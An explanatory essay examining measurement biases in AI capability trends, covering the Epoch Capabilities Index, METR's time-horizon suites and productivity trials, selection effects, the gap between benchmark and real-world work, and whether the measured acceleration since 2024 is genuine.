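Benchmarks saturate too quickly for a fixed basket of benchmarks to work, so the Epoch Capabilities Index links them through anchor models, which have been tested on more than one benchmark. The index uses all these overlaps at once, so it resembles the method of Ivancic and colleagues more than a simple chain. Each model has a single capability score, so the gap between two models can't depend on which chain of comparisons links them. Epoch AI can also revise old scores as new results arrive, whereas a consumer price index can't be revised.

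This removes chain drift but doesn't correct a bad link. In the earlier example, the old model scored 60% on the easy test, the new model scored 40% on the hard test, and the anchor scored 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, the new model is 3.58 units ahead of the old one. If the anchor has memorized some of the easy test and scores 95% on it instead, the estimated gap grows to 4.33 units, 21% more than the true gap, even though the old and new models' scores are correct. Every later model linked through this anchor gets the same extra 0.75 units, so the trend has a false jump where the tests join but shows the correct rate afterward.

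Using more anchor models reduces this distortion. If ten equally informative models linked the two tests and only one had memorized answers, the step would be about a tenth as large. This is why Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. But if all the anchors come from the same generation and were trained on the same leaked questions, their errors don't average out.

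The mix of benchmarks also affects a model's score. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. Suppose a recent model is 10 points better at coding than its other skills would suggest. If coding rises from 20% to 40% of the weight in its score, the score goes up by about 2 points. Epoch AI could avoid much of this effect by testing old models on the new benchmarks.

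Checking that the ranking of models stays the same is not enough to show that the trend is unaffected. Zhu built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for quality, then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The ranking hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1, but the distances between models changed enough to move the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds of the original estimate of 0.73.

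### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, changed the tasks, the testing software and the set of models at the same time. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and altered the definition or estimated human time of 53 others. These changes more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, AISI's widely used program.

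It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the original series. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and other models were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The table shows the doubling times in days.

| Period | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 196 |
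| 2023 onwards | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

The long-run doubling time didn't change, but this is a weaker check than it looks because METR had no new results for the three earliest models and used their old horizons in both calculations. These points are far from the rest and strongly influence the trend line. The 73 added tasks all came from HCAST and take people at least a minute, so they would probably have had little effect on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds, but their effect on GPT-3.5's horizon is harder to guess.

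The trend since 2023 did change, with its doubling time becoming 21% shorter. Older models' horizons fell (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4), while newer models' horizons rose (by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5). From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original suite and 6.5 times on the revised one.

The new doubling time of 131 days is inside the old 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR notes that these intervals show how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so their results should agree more closely than results from entirely different tasks would. The models used for the two trends also differ slightly, which may explain part of the change.

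The new software, Inspect, probably explains little of it. On the original tasks, moving to Inspect cut GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Opus 4.5's from 289 minutes to 270. This change alone would widen the gap between them by half a doubling, though some of the difference is chance. On the revised suite, METR ran three models in both the old and new software, and no horizon differed by more than three minutes. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

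METR used the same tasks for every model it re-estimated, so neither suite's trend is strictly a composition effect, though the two suites show different rates of progress. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them, and accepts that the revised suite measures a slightly different quantity. The measured rate therefore depends on the set of tasks, and quoting it without naming the set hides a source of uncertainty.

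Joining the two series would create a composition effect. Rescaling the old horizons to match the new series at GPT-5 would raise them all by 55%, while matching at the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would lower them by 57%. These choices differ by 1.9 doublings, or about eight months at the revised rate. METR re-estimated 14 models instead of one, which showed that no single conversion factor would have worked.

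### Developers who refuse to work without AI

In METR's trials of AI's effect on programmers, experienced open-source developers list tasks they plan to do, and METR randomly allows or forbids AI for each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

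| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the second trial's results unreliable because the people and tasks in it were no longer a fair sample. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

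Developers mostly withhold the tasks where they expect AI to help most, so the measured benefit is too small. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on three-quarters of tasks and 50% on the rest, and all the tasks take equally long without it. The true average saving is 20%. If developers withhold half of the tasks with large savings, those tasks fall from 25% to 14% of the total, and the measured saving is 15.7%. If the average saving a year earlier was 10%, with nothing withheld, the measured increase would be 5.7 points instead of 10.

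This bias is likely to drift, because better AI increases both the benefit of using it and developers' reluctance to work without it. Randomization doesn't help, because it allows a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submit but gives no information about the tasks they withhold.

A reanalysis supports the direction of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If a quarter of all tasks were missing and AI sped those up by 12%, the corrected average would be only 7.5%. But AI may well have sped up the missing tasks more than the submitted ones, and this calculation leaves out the developers who refused to join.

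Other problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up mainly on long tasks, the finished tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The developers who took part in both trials allow a partial comparison. Their results changed from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up, but those who returned may be the ones who least mind working without AI. METR thinks developers probably benefited more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

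METR is considering several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay could persuade more people to agree to work without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, though the tasks might be less typical of their work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but more developers might refuse, and the estimates would be less precise. METR also plans to use surveys and records of how programmers work, which don't require anyone to give up AI.

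### Samples of record-setting models

A change in the mix of models can also distort a trend. Suppose small, cheap models are always three doublings behind the flagship models of the same date, and their share of releases rises from 20% to 60% over the 24-month example, where true horizons double every six months. The average over all releases then rises by 2.8 doublings instead of four, and the measured doubling time is 8.6 months.

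Many researchers avoid this by including only models that set a record when they came out, as Ho and colleagues did when fitting their capability trend. A record-only sample shows how fast the best available model is improving. But because it selects on the measured result, a model is more likely to be included if measurement error happened to improve its result.

When several equally capable models compete for a record, the one with the most favorable error usually sets it. The record-holder's error averages 0.56 standard deviations above zero with two models and 1.54 with ten. If the number of models stays constant, this raises every record by about the same amount and doesn't change the measured rate of progress. But if the field grows from two models to ten during the 24-month example, and each measured horizon has independent noise with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the records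 gain an extra 0.49 doublings. The measured doubling time is then 5.3 months instead of six. Growing uncertainty about the strongest models would also shorten the measured doubling time, even with a constant number of models.

The type of model that sets records can also change. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The relevant rate depends on whether the question is about the best AI available or progress in one type of model.

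### Computing budgets that depend on the quality of the algorithm

Selection causes a different problem in studies of why models improve. Each year, developers use more computing power and also find better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computing or data. To separate the two, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024) compared models that differed in size, training data and date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this comparison is biased if developers choose their budgets after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example from small experiments.

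Whitfill works the argument out for the amount of training data. In simplified form, the model's error in predicting text, called the loss L, follows

log L = constant − β(log D + gt + ε),

where D is the amount of data, t is the date, β is the benefit of more data, and g is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The term ε is the part of a developer's algorithmic quality that the date doesn't explain. Outsiders can't observe it, so the fitted equation leaves it out.

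If developers with unusually good algorithms also use more data, the fit credits the data with some of the gain that came from the algorithms. It then overestimates β and underestimates g. If those developers save on data because they can win without it, the error goes the other way. Under mild conditions, Whitfill's result amounts to

error in g = −(g + m) × q/(V + q),

where m is the yearly growth in log D, V is the variance of log D around its trend, and q is the covariance between log D and ε.

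Suppose the true g is 0.45 and both m and V are 1. If q is 0.2, the estimated rate is 0.21, and if q is −0.2, it is 0.81. The selection never changes, and ε has no trend of its own. The estimated rate is still wrong because the amount of data grows over time, so any mistake about its benefit attributes some of the gains from data to algorithms, or the reverse. A constant pattern in developers' choices can therefore bias this kind of rate, even though a constant error can't bias the rate of a simple capability trend.

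Whitfill also ran simulations with the data sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. With true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, since they depend on how much hidden quality varies.

Some evidence suggests that the real error is large. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 paper estimated about 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, that paper overstated algorithmic progress roughly ninefold. However, the paper attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data, and Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass. The figure is better evidence of how much the estimate could change than of its correct value.

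Experiments that assign data or computing at random would avoid the problem. Researchers could also look for cases in which something unrelated to algorithms, such as a delayed chip delivery, changed a developer's budget. Ho and colleagues took a related approach in 2025 by estimating the benefit of computing within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family share a training recipe, so differences in hidden quality can't explain why the larger ones do better.

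Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate depended heavily on the model family they used. It was 4-fold with LLaMA 2 and 20-fold with LLaMA 3.1. The sixfold figure comes from models that set records for capability, and it rose to about ninefold when they instead used models that set records for algorithmic quality.

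## Whether the gap between tests and real work is constant

Even if evaluators prevent leaks and keep their tools and reviewers the same, a test can overstate how useful models are at work. Test tasks usually come with clear instructions and a program that scores the answer, while much paid work has neither. Evaluators can measure this gap by dividing the time horizon on tests by the horizon on real work. If the gap is constant, the measured doubling time is still correct. But if it grows from eightfold to sixteenfold over the 24-month example, the doubling time is eight months on real work, compared with six on tests.

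### Messy tasks in METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues named five ways METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and little changes unless the model changes it. They divided these differences into 16 "messiness" factors, scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on them, and compared the messier half of the tasks with the rest.

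Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, and progress on the messier half showed no sign of leveling off. These results are consistent with a steady gap between tests and real work.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are closer to real work. That is a reasonable complaint about the level of success, but a low success rate can still rise quickly.

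The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about the rate. First, a program scored both halves, so the results don't show how models progress on work that no program can score. Second, similar trends in success rates don't imply a constant gap in time horizons. If success rises from 5% to 25% on the messier half and from 40% to 60% on the tidier half, both gain 20 points. But under METR's formula with a β of 1, the horizon doubles 2.7 times on the messier half and 1.2 times on the tidier one, so the gap narrows. Kwa and colleagues say they designed these checks to detect large differences in trend. The checks don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

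### Growth rates in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated horizons from existing benchmark results in other fields. In science questions, math contests and software, the best models' horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model operates programs through the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind the other fields. This is consistent with a constant gap, since a 50-fold difference is 5.6 doublings, which take about 23 months at one doubling every four months.

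The growth rates differed more than this suggests. Horizons doubled about every 3 months on a mock version of the AIME, a US math contest, but only about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured by a different method. The table shows how quickly such differences add up, assuming a four-month doubling time for software.

| Doubling time in the other field | Doublings in a year | Its horizon relative to software's after a year |
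|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 | 8 times as long as before |
| 3 months (mock AIME) | 4 | Twice as long |
| 4 months | 3 | Unchanged |
| 6 months | 2 | Half as long |
| 20 months (self-driving) | 0.6 | About a fifth as long |

Computer use is the best example of a large but steady gap, but the growth rate of its time horizon is one of the least certain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, the main benchmark in this field, so it assumed that success fell off with task length as steeply as in its own suite. The calculated growth in the horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the assumed steepness, so if success on OSWorld really fell off twice as steeply, the horizon would have doubled only about half as many times. When METR tried the same method on LiveCodeBench, it found that the assumed curve was too shallow, which made the calculated trend too fast.

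A gap can also have a cause that developers can remove. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If that were the main problem, better clicking could close much of the gap within a few model releases. METR doubts that inaccurate clicking explains everything, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image.

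Except for self-driving, these comparisons are all between benchmarks. METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, but says it doesn't know how large the difference is or "whether it's a constant-factor or rate difference". It adds that researchers may choose to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave slower fields out of the comparison.

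### Training on work that programs can check

The main reason to expect the gap to grow is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. This is easiest when a program can score the attempts, as in programming and math. Such tasks are also the easiest to turn into tests, so training may improve models most on the kind of work in tests.

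Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and math, but warned that it may not have sped up on work whose results are harder to check. METR (2026) similarly limited its verdict on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, calling it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

How fast the gap grows depends on how much of the improvement carries over to other work. Suppose each doubling of the horizon on tests brings λ doublings on real work. After n doublings on tests, the gap has grown by

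(1 − λ)n doublings.

If λ is 0.8, the four doublings on tests in the 24-month example correspond to only 3.2 doublings on real work. The doubling time on real work is then 7.5 months instead of six, and the gap ends up 1.7 times as wide as it began. The gap stays constant only if λ is 1. It would narrow if λ were above 1, which could happen if developers turned to work they had neglected.

The gap depends on more than whether a program can check the work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, even though running code is a standard way to check it. If the tasks were equally long, these success rates would imply an 11-fold difference in horizons with a β of 1. A single figure for the gap can therefore change when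 the mix of work changes.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

In 2026, METR compared automated scores on SWE-bench Verified with the judgment of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR gave the maintainers only solutions that had passed the automated tests and counted the rest as rejected. It didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each solution.

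Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, approval was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Some of the rejected solutions had poor code quality, and some broke other code or failed to fix the problem. Unlike human programmers, the models had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they couldn't write acceptable code.

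The evidence for a growing gap is much weaker. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 20. Among models that set records at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with an interval from about −20 to 28. The gap widened by 21 points a year for Sphinx and 24 for pytest, but narrowed by 12 for scikit-learn.

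A constant rejection rate would also widen the gap in percentage points as automated scores rose. METR's results with and without the adjustment imply that automated scores averaged 57.6% and rose by about 28 points a year, while adjusted approval averaged 33.4% and rose by about 18. Average approval was therefore 0.58 times the average automated score. If that ratio had stayed constant, approval would have risen by about 16 points a year and the gap would have widened by 12, slightly more than the 9.6 that METR measured. So the study provides no evidence that maintainers were rejecting a growing share of the solutions that passed the automated tests.

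A constant rejection rate would leave the doubling time unchanged. If a fraction c of successes on a test would also count as successes at work, whatever the task length, METR's formula gives

work horizon at success rate q = h × (c/q − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon on the test. With c at 0.58, q at 50% and β at 1, the work horizon is 0.16 times h, about one-sixth of the test horizon. The multiplier is the same for every model as long as c is. But small changes in c have large effects. If c fell from 0.65 to 0.55, the multiplier would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and the gap would triple.

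METR also calculated 50% time horizons from both sets of judgments.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers' approval (minutes) | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 | 7 |

The ratio jumps between the first two models and then shows no clear trend. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it grows by about half a doubling. METR estimated that the horizon's doubling time was 9.8 months shorter under the automated tests. The 95% interval runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer, so only the difference in level is well established.

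### Evidence from work inside AI companies

Naam found a 33-fold gap at 80% success between estimates based on METR's chart and OpenAI's internal work, and puts the gap at 41-fold for Google. Naam also compares OpenAI's figure with the 26.7-hour horizon projected for the leading models on September 1, which gives a ratio of 133. OpenAI's gap therefore varies by a factor of four, or two doublings, depending on the comparison.

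Naam addresses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request contradicts itself or a necessary file doesn't exist. In the formula above, if nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, c would be 0.85 and the 80% horizon would be a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If nobody could complete 19%, it would be a twentieth. A stable share of impossible tasks could therefore produce a very large gap that didn't grow.

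Naam's evidence that the gap is widening covers June to October 2026, which is too short a period to establish a trend. Even if test horizons doubled every 3.6 months and OpenAI's internal horizon didn't change, the gap would grow by only 1.1 doublings in four months, which is about as large as the usual uncertainty in a single model's horizon.

Measures of real work can drift too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers have been giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. If these are also harder than earlier tasks of the same length, success rates will understate progress. Even so, success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. In other ways, these rates make the agents look more capable than they are on their own. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human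 intervention, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may be the ones where success is hardest to judge.

### Judgment tasks measured at one date

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

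These results show that a gap exists, but measurements at one date can't show whether it is growing. Judgment may be improving as fast as coding from a lower starting point, or it may hardly be improving. A score of zero is especially uninformative, because if reviewers read 20 proposals and found none useful, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. A rise from 0.1% to 2% would equal 4.4 doublings of the horizon with a β of 1, but a test of 20 proposals would probably find no useful ones at either rate.

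METR (2026) had reported a similar weakness in June. Agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, but did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting an adversary's behavior. The two reports used different tasks, so they can't be combined into a trend. METR could measure a trend by giving the November tasks to both older and new models, and having the same people score the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

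### How much growth these comparisons could miss

Finding a lower level and a similar slope doesn't establish that the gap is constant. In the example where λ is 0.8, progress on real work is a fifth slower than on tests, and the gap grows by 0.4 doublings a year. Suppose a study measures both horizons for 12 models over 24 months, and each horizon has independent noise with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The standard error of the gap's growth would be 0.35 doublings a year, almost as large as the growth, so the study would usually miss it. To detect it four times out of five, a study would need about 74 models over the same period, or nearly four years of models at the same release rate. METR's maintainer study covered five models over about 15 months.

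The comparisons are therefore better evidence against a rapidly growing gap than against a slowly growing one. Even slow growth matters for distant thresholds. If λ is 0.8, going from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one would take about 10 months longer on real work than on tests.

Researchers could measure usefulness directly, rather than infer it from test scores, by having people do the same task with successive models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With more models, the same design could produce a trend in usefulness to compare with the trend in test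 scores. But a program can measure how fast a script runs, so METR would also need tasks that require human judgment to find out whether usefulness grows more slowly on those tasks.

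## Was the acceleration since 2024 real or an effect of measurement?

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. By early 2026, most estimates of the recent doubling time were close to four months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimated 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1, and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported three to four months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found 3.6 months, but Newsroom America notes that their suite included tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Because the tasks changed, the drop from about 4 months to 3.6 is little evidence of a further speed-up.

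Estimates of the doubling time over short periods vary widely, but the four given here are all shorter than seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Kwa and colleagues had found 104 days for 2024 models, and METR found 89 days for models since 2024 on its revised suite.

Noise is unlikely to explain the acceleration. On the revised suite, METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, well below seven months (213 days). Even if each model's measured horizon had independent noise with a standard deviation of half a doubling, with 12 models over 24 months, a four-month doubling time would differ from a seven-month one by about five standard errors. A bias that changed over time could still have produced the difference.

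### Epoch AI's four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four series: its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several math benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model gets five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and has no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. The slowest-growing was a straight line and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The curves in between included a quadratic, an exponential, a line with one breakpoint, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models only, measured how well it predicted the models of the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. A curve that bends to follow noise predicts later models poorly.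 The conclusions held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

Three of the four series showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On the fourth series, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

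WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers haven't focused their recent training on tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three series that did accelerate mostly measure programming and math, and they overlap because the math benchmarks are largely a subset of those in the main index.

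Testing a trend against later results protects against overfitting but not against a bias that changes steadily over time. If leaked test data or better scaffolds inflate scores a little more each month, a curve fitted to those scores will still predict the next six months well.

### The drift needed for a false acceleration

The table shows how much the test's exaggeration must have grown over 24 months to produce each measured rate if the true doubling time stayed at seven months.

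| Measured doubling time | False doublings in 24 months | Growth in the exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.6 | 6-fold |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 9-fold |
| 89 days | 4.8 | 28-fold |

The exaggeration must also have started growing, or grown faster, around 2024, because a steady drift since 2019 wouldn't have created an acceleration.

Except for the last row, the next table lists errors whose size someone has estimated. The last row is the invented example from earlier, in which the number of developers competing for each record grows from two to ten.

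| Source of error | Possible inflation of recent growth (doublings) |
|---|---|
| Penalty in METR's curve fitting, since removed | 0.3 |
| Estimated task times above eight hours | 0.2 |
| Random errors in human times (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.6 |
| Public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.7 |
| New tasks in the January 2026 suite (GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.8 |
| More developers competing for records | 0.5 |

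These add up to 3.1 doublings, enough to explain a measured doubling time of four months and nearly enough to explain one of 3.6 months. But the sum greatly overstates their effect on the trend, because the errors in human times and the public tasks mainly affect Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting for both lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, or by 1.2 doublings. If only the models from the last tenth of a 24-month period were inflated that much, a true doubling time of 4.5 months would appear as 4.0 months.

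The acceleration was also visible before Opus 4.6 came out and before METR added the new tasks. On the original suite, METR found a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole series.

Some errors may hide progress instead, such as leaving out failed human attempts or giving newer models too few tokens.

Developers may train on tasks similar to those in METR's suite, and scaffolds have changed along with the models. There is no reliable estimate of the error from either on this suite. On SWE-bench Verified, heavier elicitation added about 1.7 doublings. If a change that large affected METR's series entirely after 2024, it and the 1.2 doublings from Opus 4.6 would together exceed the required 2.6. This would take several errors near their largest known size, all in the same direction and affecting models throughout the period. It is much more plausible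 that errors explain only part of the acceleration. If the exaggeration doubled over 24 months, a measured doubling time of four months would correspond to a true one of 4.8 months.

Errors in human times probably didn't cause the bend in 2024. Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed, which doesn't depend on how long the tasks take people. That share also rose along a roughly straight line until about 2024 and then along a steeper one. Each six percentage points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian calculated ability scores without assuming a linear relationship between human time and difficulty, and those scores also closely follow METR's horizons. If measurement did cause the bend, the reason must therefore be which tasks the suite contains, how evaluators ran the models, or what the models had trained on.

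### Lewis's shared-artifact objection

Lewis doubts that the Epoch index and METR's horizons are independent evidence of acceleration. Benchmark designers want tests that distinguish between current models, so the tests change along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in math, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If these benchmarks shifted the index towards reasoning, it would overstate how fast reasoning models' general capabilities improved.

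Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so scores on them rise faster as capability increases. Without a statistical adjustment that moderates extreme slopes, the ratio is about two. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a shallower slope. The math index includes one older, shallower benchmark, and its bend looks smaller than the main index's, though Lewis acknowledges that this impression may be wishful thinking.

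METR's suite could have a similar fault where its very short SWAA tasks end and the longer HCAST tasks begin. Models' scores started to rise faster at about 25%, which is close to that point. HCAST tasks may separate models more sharply because each takes many steps. For example, if a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task of 20 such steps rises from 12% to 36%. The gain is 0.75 logits on the single step and 1.4 on the whole task. Steady improvement would then look faster once models reached the longer tasks. The same fault could also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR changed its failures on easy tasks to successes.

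The objection is stronger for METR's suite than for the Epoch index. METR fits one curve to both kinds of task, so a difference between them distorts the fit. Epoch AI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks needn't distort the index. Lewis concedes this, and adds that the older benchmarks may look shallow only because most of the models tested score near the maximum. The evidence is consistent with both a measurement artifact and real acceleration.

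A shift in emphasis toward reasoning tests would have to be very large to explain the whole change in the Epoch index. The index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, a difference of 16 points over two years. If the weight of reasoning tests doubled from 20% to 40%, recent models would need to be 80 points better at reasoning than at everything else to produce that difference. Even if the weight rose from 20% to 80%, the gap would have to be 27 points, which is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

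A shared measurement artifact also can't easily explain the dates of the speed-ups. In a 2026 comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist broke the Epoch index down by developer. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's showed no speed-up until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. If the scale used for both companies exaggerated gains above the level of the best models in mid-2024, Anthropic's next models should have appeared to speed up too, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already at that level. A shift towards reasoning tests could produce different dates if Anthropic had adopted reasoning later, but it had offered a reasoning model since early 2025. The data for individual developers are sparse, so the dates are approximate.

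There is less evidence against an artifact at the boundary in METR's suite. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, and about three months for 2025 alone. Crossing the boundary could raise the measured rate once, but it wouldn't explain a further rise among models that had already crossed it. However, the 2025 figure is based on only a few models.

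### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another way to check for acceleration is to use a measure with different weaknesses. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss on a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ before seeing it. Lower is better. This loss is also called log-perplexity. It requires no human times, scaffolds or graders, and every model can predict the same text.

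OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes loss as a good candidate for tracking progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

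The break came more than a year after the speed-up in the capability measures, so it doesn't confirm the 2024 acceleration. But the absence of a break in 2024 isn't good evidence that the acceleration was a measurement artifact. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On METR's revised suite, o3's time horizon was about 20 times as long as GPT-4o's.

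Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index sped up in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise test scores with little change in loss. They published the idea in a preliminary note that had received less review than METR's reports.

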